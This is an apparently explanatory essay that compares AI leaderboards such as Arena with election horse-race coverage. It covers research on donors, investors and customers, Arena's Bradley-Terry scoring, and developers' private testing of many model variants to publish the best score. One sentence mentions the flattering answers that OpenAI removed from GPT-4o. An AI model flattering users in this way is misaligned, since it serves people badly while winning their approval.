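# AI leaderboards and horse-race coverage: do public rankings push developers toward benchmark spin and away from safety work?

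## What horse-race coverage and AI leaderboards are

Horse-race coverage is election news about who is ahead or behind and who is gaining or losing, rather than about policy. It usually covers polls, delegate counts, fundraising totals and campaign tactics. An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by their test scores or users' votes. Both give people who have no time to study the candidates or models a simple ranking that changes often enough to make news.

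Political scientists have long studied how horse-race coverage affects voters and donors, and the comparison with AI draws on their work. The hypothesis is that public rankings push developers, the companies and laboratories that build and release AI models, to chase rank, present their scores in the best light and neglect safety work. Safety work here means testing for dangerous abilities and behaviour, building safeguards, doing alignment research (which tries to make models pursue the goals their makers intend), and publishing the results.

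### How much election news is about the race

*News Coverage of the 2016 Presidential Primaries* (Patterson, 2016) used coding by the research firm Media Tenor to sort US primary coverage by three television networks and five newspapers between 1 January and 7 June 2016. The competitive game (polls, results, delegate counts, tactics) took 56% of the coverage. The election process, such as the timetable and the rules, took 33%, and substance took 11%, according to *Harvard Study Shows How Useless Mainstream Media Was in 2016 Primary* (Gripp, 2016). Patterson counted the candidates' character, leadership and personal history as substance, along with policy.

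These are estimates, and the line between game and process is imprecise. Media Tenor's categories did not fit Patterson's, so he first estimated the substantive share, counting generously, and then divided the rest by tone. Statements favourable or unfavourable to a candidate counted as game, and neutral ones as process, so a neutrally worded poll result would count as process. Patterson judged that other methods would have changed the numbers somewhat but not the order of the categories, which is plausible given the gap between 11% and 33%.

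Primaries are also an extreme case, since fifty state contests in a few months keep giving reporters fresh results, while a candidate's policies rarely change from one day to the next. But horse-race coverage is also common in local US election news, where the American Press Institute, a journalism organisation, found polls, campaign money or the state of the race in 60% of stories, and explicit mentions of frontrunners, underdogs or tight contests in 41%. Publishers have a reason to run these stories. After controls for outlet, length and type of race, a story with all three elements was predicted to draw 4,176 page views, against 2,448 for a story with none, though readers did not stay on the page any longer.

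A candidate's rank affects the tone of news coverage as well as the amount. Ted Cruz and Marco Rubio were nearly tied after the first four Republican contests of 2016, with 17 and 15 projected delegates and never more than five percentage points between them in any state. Cruz had won Iowa, while Rubio had not won a state. News statements about Cruz were 55% positive, and those about Rubio were 61% negative. Patterson attributes the difference to Cruz's Iowa win. A bad debate also hurt Rubio, so the case is not a clean test, but it suggests that rank can matter a lot even when the gap between candidates is small.

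### What it does to audiences

Critics usually complain that such coverage leaves people ignorant of policy and sour about politics. *The Consequences of Strategic News Coverage for Democracy* (Zoizner, 2021) is a meta-analysis that pools 54 findings from 32 studies with 38,658 respondents. Strategic coverage includes horse-race reporting and stories about politicians' tactics. Zoizner found that it raised political cynicism by 0.32 standard deviations and lowered knowledge of political substance by 0.31. The effect on cynicism is modest. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who saw strategic coverage was more cynical than about 63% of those who did not. Zoizner found no evidence that the coverage reduces participation.

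Two decades earlier, Zhao and Bleske (1998), in *Horse-race polls and audience issue learning*, had argued almost the opposite, that polls draw people into election news, where they also learn about policy. During the 1992 presidential election, they ran a controlled experiment, a one-time statewide survey, and a panel survey that questioned people in three counties twice. All three linked horse-race polls to better knowledge of the issues. In both surveys, people who saw more polls or followed them more closely also followed more election news in general, and people who followed more election news knew more. These surveys cannot rule out that people interested in politics simply follow more polls and news and know more about the issues, so the evidence that polls cause learning comes mostly from the experiment.

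The results conflict less than they seem to. Zhao and Bleske studied polls, which are only one part of strategic coverage, and their mechanism concerns whether people turn to election news at all. A poll may well bring in a reader who then learns less from a story about tactics than from one about policy. Zoizner's evidence on the broader style of reporting is stronger because it covers many studies and settings. The effects are not all bad. *Strategy News Is Good News*, which combines a survey experiment with a cross-sectional analysis, reports that strategic coverage lowers hostility towards the opposing party.

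### Benchmarks and the two kinds of leaderboard

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions with an answer key, or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. Every model is given the same tasks, so other people can repeat the test and compare results over time. But because the tasks don't change, public questions can end up in a model's training data, and the benchmark stops distinguishing between models once most of them answer nearly everything correctly.

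Some leaderboards rank models by users' votes instead of marking answers against a key. Users ask their own questions and vote for the answers they like better. This keeps the questions fresh and covers qualities that can't be marked against a key, such as clarity or tone, but a wrong answer can win if it reads well. In July 2026 Arena, which runs the vote-based leaderboard of the same name, added a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference.

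Both kinds are subject to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Under this law, a measure stops being a good guide to what it measured once people have a reason to raise it for its own sake.

### From a vote to a rank on Arena

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS. It later became a company called LMArena and changed its name to Arena in January 2026. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, according to Arena (2026).

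On Arena, a user types a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The site reveals the models' names only after the user votes for the better answer, according to Arena's *How It Works*. Arena's *FAQ* adds that votes on named models do not count towards the ranking. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the table, and allows developers to test unreleased versions privately beforehand.

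Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary one-to-one chats. It turns a tenth of these chats into anonymous pairings partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that users in these votes favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat. Arena estimates the size of each bias and corrects the scores for it.

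Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, to turn votes on pairs into a ranking that includes models never compared directly, such as current models and those that left the site years ago. The method gives each AI model a single number for strength and assumes that A's chance of beating B depends only on the gap between their numbers. A computer then finds the numbers that make the recorded votes most likely. Elo chess ratings follow a similar formula but change after every game. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that a rating updated this way never settles on a model's true strength, whereas a fit to all the votes together does, provided that a fixed true strength exists.

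If R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are the two Arena scores, the predicted chance that A wins is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, the power of ten is 1 and A's chance of winning is one half. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and the power of ten is about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or about 64%, of votes. Gaps add up, so if A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula gives A a 76% chance against C, even if the two were never compared directly. These percentages are approximate because users often declare ties, and the basic formula has no term for them.

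Leads at the top of the table are much smaller than 100 points. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google. A 7-point lead corresponds to 51% of votes between two models. In another snapshot of Arena's text table, the leader was 87 points above the model in hundredth place and would be expected to win 62% of votes against it.

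Ranking each model by a single number is a strong simplification. Answers can win because of how they look, so LMSYS (2024) introduced a version of the ranking that adjusts for length and for the number of headings, bold phrases and list items. A model's strength also varies by task. On the day Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first for creative writing and eighth overall (Arena, 2026).

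Uneven numbers of votes cause a different problem. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had taken part in a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was. Glicko, a rating system common in e-sports, gave the most consistent results. The ranking code LMArena published in December 2025 weights models with few comparisons differently to address the same imbalance.

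That code also computes a 95% confidence interval for each score, using a method that should capture the true value about 95 times in 100. More votes make the interval narrower. In the snapshot with the 87-point gap, the leader scored 1526 ± 10 from 4,273 votes, and the runner-up scored 1522 ± 5 from 20,779 votes. The intervals overlap, so nobody can be confident which of the two is ahead.

Arena used to show such cases as tied ranks. In November 2025 it began giving every model its own rank and showing the uncertainty separately as a "rank spread", which runs from the model's best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit exceeds its lower limit. The leader's interval ran from 1516 to 1536. No model's interval lay entirely above that, and two other models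 had upper limits above 1516, so the leader's spread was 1 to 3. A model in 24th place with 3,995 votes had a spread of 9 to 50.

Arena uses a rather loose rule that calls two models tied when their rank spreads overlap. The fourth-placed model's spread, 3 to 10, touched the leader's at rank 3, although its score range, 1501 to 1513, was entirely below the leader's. Still, the spread holds the useful information. Someone who reads only the rank column will see a clear winner, even though the order of the top three is statistically uncertain, much as coverage of Cruz and Rubio drew a distinction between two candidates who were barely apart in delegates.

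### What matches what

| In an election | In AI | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Poll | Leaderboard | Both give a current standing, with sampling error when the ranking comes from votes. |
| Candidate | Developer | A candidate is both the contestant and the one who campaigns. Leaderboards rank models; developers do the campaigning. |
| Donor | Investor or paying customer | All of them supply money, for different reasons. |
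| Press | News outlets, leaderboard operators, developers' own announcements | An operator such as Arena both produces the ranking and publicises it. |
| Policy substance | Safety work | Policy is what the coverage leaves out. Safety work is something a developer does or fails to do. |

AI leaderboards, like election campaigns, provide a steady supply of news. Arena's changelog lists a new model or a change of method on 19 of the first 26 days of October 2026.

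Policy substance is the weakest match. Research on horse-race coverage mostly concerns what audiences learn, and Zoizner's result does not show that candidates stop having policies when reporters ignore them. Its direct counterpart in AI would be a public that knows a lot about which model is ahead and little about which one is safe. The claim that developers do less safety work goes a good deal further, and it needs four links:

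1. **Rankings move money.** Investors or customers have to respond to the standings themselves. The nearest election evidence is the political scientist Diana Mutz's study of donations in the 1988 primaries.
2. **Developers game the ranking.** Leaderboard gaming means raising a model's rank by means that do not make it correspondingly better for users.
3. **Developers spin their scores.** Benchmark spin means choosing, framing or displaying true scores so that a model looks further ahead than the full results show.
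4. **Safety work loses out.** The contest for rank has to take money, staff or time from safety work that the developer would otherwise have done.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. Developers might chase rank for prestige, or to attract researchers, even if investors ignored it. Gaming and spin could be common in a company that never cuts its safety budget, and a company that reports its scores honestly could still cut its testing short to release a model first. The claim about safety work therefore needs its own evidence, however strong the proof that developers game leaderboards.

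## Does money follow the standings?

In US presidential primaries, donations respond to news about who is gaining and who is losing, but not always in the leader's favour. Lukewarm supporters give more when their candidate seems to be rising, while devoted supporters give more when their candidate seems to be in trouble. The evidence on AI is thinner. Share prices and customers react to strong new models, but a strong model usually gets a high rank at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether the rank itself attracts any money.

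### Donations in the 1988 Democratic primaries

Mutz (1995), in *Effects of Horse-Race Coverage on Campaign Coffers*, followed donations to the four leading candidates for the 1988 Democratic nomination: Michael Dukakis, Richard Gephardt, Al Gore and Jesse Jackson. She was looking for strategic contributing, in which people who already like a candidate decide when to give based on the candidate's perceived chances. Donations from new supporters won over by good news don't count as strategic.

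Donors can have two opposite reasons for doing this. In hesitancy-based giving, a donor who would be content with several candidates waits until one looks able to win, to avoid wasting money. In loyalty-based giving, a donor devoted to one candidate gives after bad news, because the campaign needs help then. Fundraising letters that warn of imminent defeat appeal to this loyalty.

Mutz used surveys of each candidate's supporters to predict which kind of giving would dominate for that candidate. In a February 1988 poll, 71% of Jackson's supporters favoured him strongly, compared with 34% of Gore's, 20% of Dukakis's and a similar share of Gephardt's. Jackson's and Gore's supporters also thought their candidate was ideologically distinct from the rest of the field. Mutz therefore expected loyalty-based giving for Jackson and, with less confidence, for Gore, and hesitancy-based giving for Dukakis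 and Gephardt.

Mutz measured news coverage by its horse-race spin, the weekly ratio of stories that showed a candidate winning or gaining to stories that showed the candidate losing or slipping. She drew a random sample of 1,000 Associated Press stories for each candidate (929 for Gephardt, who left the race three weeks before it was settled). A computer program classified every paragraph by its wording. For example, "Dukakis outscored Jackson" counted for Dukakis and against Jackson. The program agreed with a human coder on about 85% of the paragraphs she checked.

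For donations, she used federal records of individual gifts of $200 or more from July 1987 onwards, which gave her 42 weeks of data for three candidates and 39 for Gephardt. She counted gifts rather than dollars, because the size of a gift depends heavily on how rich the donor is. Cheques also take time to arrive, so she compared each week's donations with the news from two to five weeks earlier. In simplified notation, her model for each candidate was

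$$D_t = a + b_1 S + b_2 V + b_3 P + b_4 M + b_5 W + b_6 A_t$$

D<sub>t</sub> is the number of donations to the candidate in week t, and S is horse-race spin. V is the candidate's advantage in the polls, P the primary results so far, M the amount of coverage and W the money already raised. The last five are averages over the period two to five weeks before week t. A<sub>t</sub> is the average number of donations to the other candidates in the same week, and including it removes seasonal swings that affected everyone. The coefficient of interest, b<sub>1</sub>, is the change in weekly donations when the spin ratio rises by one, for example from balanced coverage to coverage with twice as many positive stories as negative ones.

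| Candidate | Supporters' commitment | Change in weekly donations when coverage was twice as positive as negative, against balanced coverage | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gephardt | Weak | +98 | Hesitancy |
| Dukakis | Weak | +122 | Hesitancy |
| Gore | Moderate | −28 | Loyalty |
| Jackson | Strong | −20 | Loyalty |

The Dukakis estimate is the least certain of the four, as it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, while the others are significant at the usual 5% level. For both Dukakis and Gephardt, this change in spin had about the same effect on donations as a two-point gain in the polls. Each point brought Dukakis nearly 60 more donations a week and Gephardt just over 40.

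Mutz concludes that loyalty-based giving had a much weaker effect. That is true of the number of donations, but Jackson received far fewer recorded donations overall. Her chart of his weekly donations goes up to about 80, while the one for Dukakis goes up to 600. Relative to those figures, the effect on Jackson was at least as large as the effect on Dukakis.

The coverage may not have caused the donations. Official fundraising figures came out only every few months, which makes it less likely that reporters were writing more favourably about candidates because they were raising a lot of money. Mutz also repeated the analysis without stories about campaign finance, and again without stories based on polls, and the results barely changed. She could not exclude a third factor, such as a popular policy proposal that improved a candidate's coverage first and brought in donations later. There is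 also some doubt about the order of events in Jackson's chart, where his donations seem to move before his coverage once voting began.

The data are also limited, with some 40 weeks per candidate for a model with six predictors, and the poll that measured supporters' commitment came late in the period. But all four effects were in the direction Mutz predicted, and she had found a similar pattern among the 1988 Republicans. Better coverage went with more donations to Bob Dole and Jack Kemp and fewer to Pat Robertson, whose followers were highly committed. It made no difference to donations to George Bush, the frontrunner. The consistency across eight candidates is better evidence than any single estimate.

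Every candidate has more than one kind of donor, so the two patterns can partly cancel out in the totals. Norris (2018) argues in *Follow the Money* that some donors choose whom to support for both ideological and strategic reasons.

Mutz wrote that horse-race coverage might be shallow and lazy, but that the activists who used it were "anything but lazy", because they sent money where it had a chance of helping. Her results support the claim that standings affect where donors send money. They are not evidence that the prospect of money makes candidates game or spin their standing, because she did not measure what campaigns did to win better coverage.

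### Later primaries

The pattern held in the 2012 Republican primaries. In *Small donors still put their money behind candidates who are already falling*, the political scientist Dan Cassino (2016) compared daily donations with news coverage over the previous three days, for 265 days up to April 2012. Small donors (up to $200) responded to Fox News and hardly at all to the evening news on the main networks. Large donors ($2,500 or more) mostly did the reverse. For a candidate at 2% in the polls, one favourable statement on Fox brought in a little over $5,000 in small donations, and even an unfavourable one brought in about $1,900.

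Large and small donors also responded differently to the polls. Both gave more to candidates who stood higher, but large donors also gave far more to a candidate who had climbed to 20% than to one who had dropped to 20%, while small donors treated the two alike. Cassino calls the small donors less rational for this, although someone who gives to a falling candidate may just be loyal in Mutz's sense. Mitt Romney, the frontrunner, did not fit the pattern, and Cassino left him out of the main analysis. Bad coverage reduced Romney's small donations and increased his large ones, apparently because large donors wanted to bolster him.

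Cassino's 2018 article on the same primaries, *Coverage and Campaign Coffers in 2012*, reports that its results "largely confirm" Mutz's. Both large and small donors behaved strategically, but large donors were better at putting money where it could make a difference. *Small Campaign Donors* (Bouton, Cagé and colleagues, 2022) supports part of this with a much bigger dataset of 340 million contributions made between 2005 and 2020. It found that small donors act less strategically than large ones and respond more to how prominent a candidate is. Mutz's favourable verdict is based on gifts of $200 or more, so it may not extend to the small online donors who have since become important.

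If money follows the standings and also improves them, an early lead could sustain itself whether or not the candidate deserved it. Feigenbaum and Shelton (2012) tested this in *The Vicious Cycle*. They matched daily donations to 26 candidates in six nomination contests between 1996 and 2008 with daily prices from the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a given candidate wins. A price of 30 cents on a contract that pays a dollar implies roughly a 30% chance of winning.

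A 10% rise in a candidate's price led to about 3.5% more in donations. The effect grew as a candidate's chances improved. The exceptions were George W. Bush and Al Gore in 2000, who led throughout and whose donors did not need reassurance. Feigenbaum and Shelton interpret the effect as causal because a campaign needs time to record a cheque, spend the money and win people over, so a day's donations should not change the odds within the same week.

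Spending also slightly improved a candidate's chances. An extra $1 million raised the estimated chance of winning by up to 1.75 percentage points, and the same amount spent by opponents lowered it by up to one point. News of a good fundraising total had no detectable effect. Of 45 such announcements, five had effects that were significant at the 10% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. Money seems to have helped candidates through spending rather than by signaling their strength.

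Feigenbaum and Shelton then simulated a race between two identical candidates, one of whom started with an undeserved 67–33 lead in the market. The leader raised more money, but seven months later the lead had shrunk to 52–48. Real frontrunners usually keep their leads longer than that, so they must have some other advantage, such as being better candidates.

This suggests that a lucky or inflated rank might bring an AI developer some money but not a lasting lead. But the simulated lead faded because campaign spending does little to change a candidate's odds of winning. A developer that can turn extra money into a better model might benefit much more from an early lead than a candidate does.

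### How investors react to new models

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by the economist Marco Taboga (2026), compares share prices around the releases of two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Taboga finds that the overall market fell by similar amounts both times, but the losses for individual companies were very different.

| Company | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
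|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

Zhipu's fall looks most like a reaction to the standings. Until Kimi K3 appeared, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had the highest score of any open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took that lead and came third among all models. GLM-5.2 did not get worse in those two days. It still produced text more than five times as fast as Kimi K3, and running the whole index with it cost $712, compared with $2,437 for Kimi K3.

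But it had also gained a serious competitor. An investor who had tried Kimi K3 and been impressed would have had the same reason to sell without ever looking at the index. The July window also overlapped with earnings season, while semiconductor shares were falling more widely and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga presents the figures as descriptive and does not try to isolate the effect of the release.

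Companies with other businesses mostly did better. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi all run large AI laboratories and publish open-weight models, but shares in Alibaba and Tencent barely moved and Xiaomi's rose 3.9%. Futures tied to Anthropic and OpenAI, two US developers not yet listed on a stock exchange, fell 1.8% and 5.0% respectively, though thin trading makes those prices less reliable. Taboga's explanation is that a new rival hurts a company most when it has little to sell except its model. If so, a drop in the rankings would matter far more to some developers than to others.

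Benchmark scores alone do not explain the market reaction to DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek published the model's scores on 20 January, but prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after outside analyses and the first adoption figures. Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers use, had the largest loss in the table. Investors seem to have reacted to DeepSeek's claim that it had trained a strong model very cheaply, which made them doubt future demand for chips. The scores still mattered, because a cheap but weak model would not have worried investors.

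Studies of many releases don't depend on one dramatic week. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares shares that are highly exposed to AI with those that are less exposed. For 29 releases by leading developers, the highly exposed shares did better by about 1.1 percentage points over the three days around the release, after adjusting for movements in the whole market. For 36 releases by other developers, the difference was about 0.3 points. Investors apparently pay more attention to the leading group. But the study groups releases by developer rather than by rank, and it tracks AI-exposed companies in general, so it cannot show that a developer gains from ranking first.

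Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, looked at yields on long-term US government bonds around 47 model releases. Yields fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the typical release of a closed model, one whose developer keeps its weights private, and rose by about the same amount around the typical open-weight release. Neither the model's Arena score nor its distance from the best model of the time made a meaningful difference.

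This is only weak evidence against a ranking effect. Bond yields reflect expectations about the whole economy, and which company is ahead may matter little to the economy. Björkegren also took all the scores from a single day in August 2025, so they were not always the scores investors saw when a model came out.

A single developer's share price would be a better test, but investors can judge a model itself as well as its scores. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, any rise in the shares of its parent company, Alphabet, could have reflected either. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly only since November 2026, which leaves too few changes in rank to study.

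### What customers pay for

Customers should be easier to study, because some can switch models with very little effort. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. It publishes how much people use each model, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for. If rankings influence customers' choices anywhere, they should do so on OpenRouter.

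Usage shifts quickly to new models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the most-used model usually kept its place for only a few months. The ten most popular models of December 2025 had about 60% of all usage, and none had existed in February. Programmers moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, almost as soon as each came out. Models with better scores also had higher prices, by about 3.9% for each extra point on the Artificial Analysis index.

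Yet most customers do not buy the top model. On Demirer and colleagues' rescaled version of the index, the best model available in December 2025 scored just over 0.7, but nine-tenths of usage went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. Models used for programming averaged 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation, where a weaker model is good enough and costs less. People using AI for marketing and trivia were also slow to adopt new versions.

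Customers also tend to stay with the same supplier. New models in Anthropic's Sonnet series took most of their users from older Sonnet models and had little effect on rivals. More than half of the firms in the study used only one model in a given month, and most of the others used a single model for over 90% of their work. When the top of a leaderboard changes, firms like these may try the new leader without moving much of their spending to it.

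*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage, reports that people will pay more for a model that is clearly better or that they trust more. Price can still outweigh a lead in quality. According to Taboga, the share of OpenRouter usage going to closed models from the four leading US developers fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. Usage of these models nearly tripled in those six months, but usage of cheaper models grew much faster. One start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

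Sudden success can also bring more customers than a developer can serve. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions because it lacked computing capacity. Investors were still interested, and Moonshot was reportedly seeking a stock-market listing at about $30 billion, roughly a hundred times its annual recurring revenue. That valuation depends mostly on what investors expect the company to become, and a high score from a little-known developer may well influence those expectations.

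A developer's rank can also mislead readers about who its competitors are. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student study at New York University, analysed 27 weeks of usage up to February 2026, treating open-weight and proprietary models as two groups. When a product became more expensive, demand for others in the same group rose about 15 times as strongly as demand for those in the other group. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 10 to 49, but even its lower end implies a sharply divided market.

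Arena's main table ranks proprietary and open-weight models together. A proprietary model that falls from second to fifth may lose few customers if the three models that overtook it are open-weight, but could lose many if they are proprietary. This is an inference from how customers respond to prices. Lisk used Arena scores to account for differences in quality but recorded them only once, at the end of the period, so the study cannot show what happens when a model's rank changes.

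### Telling rank apart from quality

A better model would attract customers and investors even if nobody published a leaderboard. The ranking has its own effect only if people would respond differently to the same model at a different rank. Mutz faced a similar problem and controlled for polls and primary results to test whether favourable coverage brought candidates more money than their actual support would explain. Neither Taboga nor Demirer and colleagues separate rank from quality in this way.

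Arena now gives separate ranks to models that are nearly tied, so researchers could test the effect of rank by comparing usage or share prices for those models. If first place brings in noticeably more money than a statistically equal second place, the rank itself must be responsible.

Changes in Arena's scoring rules are useful for the same reason, because they can move a model up or down overnight without altering it. Researchers can also use cases in which a developer obtained a rank that its public model did not deserve, as Meta did with Llama 4 in 2025. They can run such tests with the full leaderboard history that Arena released as a public dataset in April 2026 and the usage data that OpenRouter publishes by model.

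Betting markets could help with the share-price version. The betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi have offered contracts that pay out according to which company leads Arena's table. Money in these contracts follows the rank by definition, though none of it goes to the developer. Their prices are also less informative about quality than the ones Feigenbaum and Shelton used. The Iowa contracts paid out on who won a nomination, while an Arena contract pays out on the leaderboard itself, so a trader who expects a mediocre model to come first should still bet on it.

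They are useful to researchers because they record what people expected, and share prices should respond only to surprises. If traders already gave a company a 95% chance of taking first place, its shares would hardly move when it did, and someone who looked only at that day would wrongly conclude that investors ignore the rankings.

### Which investors resemble which donors

Investors who would be happy to own any of several AI companies are the closest counterpart to hesitant donors. They have no attachment to a particular developer, so a small sign of who is ahead can settle their choice. A software company that buys through OpenRouter is much like them. Mutz's results suggest that favourable coverage most influences uncommitted buyers and investors like these.

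The big technology companies that have invested in developers and also do business with them are more like loyal donors. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which named Amazon's cloud service as its primary training partner. If Anthropic fell behind, Amazon would have a reason to help it recover, much as Romney's large donors gave more after bad coverage. But even the large investors hedge. According to Taboga, Amazon has also invested in OpenAI. Feigenbaum and Shelton note that the largest campaign donors, too, very often support more than one candidate.

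The comparison between campaign donors and investors is limited, because investors want a return. In 1988, individuals could legally give a primary candidate no more than $1,000, which was too little to buy a favour, and most donors gave for social or political reasons. They could not get their money back if the candidate lost support, whereas shareholders can sell. Investors who buy more shares after bad news may also be doing so because they think the price has fallen too far, rather than out of loyalty.

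Mutz's distinction between liking a candidate and expecting the candidate to win also doesn't apply to someone who invests purely for profit. A donor can prefer Jackson and expect Dukakis to win, but such an investor prefers a developer because of its prospects. Strategic contributing, an exception that Mutz had to search for among donors, is therefore normal among investors. Customers have less reason to behave this way. Money given to a losing candidate is largely wasted, but a company that pays for the third-best model still gets a model that works.

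Investors and customers can also find out much more for themselves. Mutz mentions a group of donors who tried to hire the polling firm Gallup to assess two candidates' chances before giving any money. Private tests of this kind are routine for a business choosing an AI model, which can run several models on its own work and compare the results. Taboga notes that some companies have built their own sets of tests. A large investor can do the same, and may also be able to negotiate access to a developer's accounts or an unreleased model. Investors and customers who know more about quality learn less from a public ranking.

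Small shareholders have fewer ways to check. They may be more like the small donors in Cassino's and Bouton's research, who respond to whoever is prominent, although nobody has shown this for AI shares. If small shareholders do follow the rankings, better-informed investors have a reason to watch them too, because the price they can sell at depends on what other buyers believe. Investors with private access to a model would then rely less on its rank to judge the model, but could still use the rank to judge the market. A developer would gain most from a high rank just before selling shares to the public.

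## How developers have gamed AI leaderboards

Developers have raised their ranks by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score, and by entering a version the public could not use. Some have also trained on questions like those on a leaderboard. The best-documented case is Meta's Llama 4 in 2025. Arena has since tightened its rules, but developers can still test many unreleased versions there without publishing the scores.

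A developer games a leaderboard when its rank rises by more than its released model improves. If it learns from Arena votes that people prefer shorter answers and then releases a model that gives them, that isn't gaming, because users benefit too. LMArena, as Arena was then called, made a similar distinction in 2025. According to the news site The Decoder, it said it was "a positive thing" if private testing helped developers fit their models to millions of people's preferences. That is fair, but people can also vote for answers that serve them badly, such as the flattery that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o that year.

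### Private testing on Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, used records of two million Arena votes covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on Arena, so they had a stake in the result. They had noticed that users were voting on Cohere's open-weight model Aya Expanse less often than on proprietary models. When they asked Arena's organisers about this in November 2024, they learned that some developers were testing several unreleased versions at once.

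To find these versions, the team collected about 5,800 of Arena's paired comparisons between January and March 2025 and recorded how the unnamed models identified themselves. They counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. Reka, a small start-up, had one, and academic laboratories had none. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that only one of Meta's 27 versions became public, and it ranked second.

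The leaderboard's history also suggests that developers test models privately. Google took first place with an experimental Gemini model on 14 November 2024. OpenAI overtook it with a new GPT-4o on 20 November, and Google regained the lead with another Gemini a day later. A developer can hardly build and test a new model in a week, so Singh and colleagues infer that Google was already testing several versions.

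LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the charge of favouritism. LMArena said that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But it promised that future rules would "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the published policy had not made this clear and that small laboratories may not have known they could do so.

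### Why the best of several scores is too high

If a developer enters ten identical copies of a model on Arena under different codenames, their scores will differ by chance because they face different users, questions and opponents. If the developer then publishes only the highest score, it will usually overstate how good the model is. A political campaign would gain in the same way by commissioning ten polls and releasing only the best one.

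If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value. LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks models on web development, gives an idea of what this means in points. On 9 January 2026, the model in second place scored 1481 ± 17 from 1,647 votes. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations in each direction, so one standard deviation was 17/1.96, or about 8.7 points. The expected gain from publishing the best of ten identical copies is then

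$$1.54 \times 8.7 \approx 13 \text{ points}$$

The gain grows more and more slowly as the developer adds copies:

| Identical copies tested | Expected lead of the best score, in standard deviations | In Arena points, with about 1,650 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 13 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 17 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 20 |

A 13-point lead over an equally good model is small, equivalent to winning 52% of votes instead of 50%. But it was exactly the gap between second and fourth place on that day's table. Quadrupling the number of votes halves the standard deviation and, with it, the developer's advantage.

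Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself in March 2025. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the organisers they were the same model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism that a developer can choose the luckier of two equally good entries.

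The team also entered two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. Each version was slightly better than the other on some benchmarks, so some of that gap may have been real.

### How large the gain is in practice

When the versions differ in quality, the one with the best score is likely to be better than average. Suppose the true strengths of ten versions have a standard deviation of 15 points, and chance adds random error with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 17 points, and the best score should be about 27 points above the average. True differences account for three-quarters of the variance (15² out of 15² + 8.7²), so about 20 of the 27 points reflect a better model and about 7 are luck.

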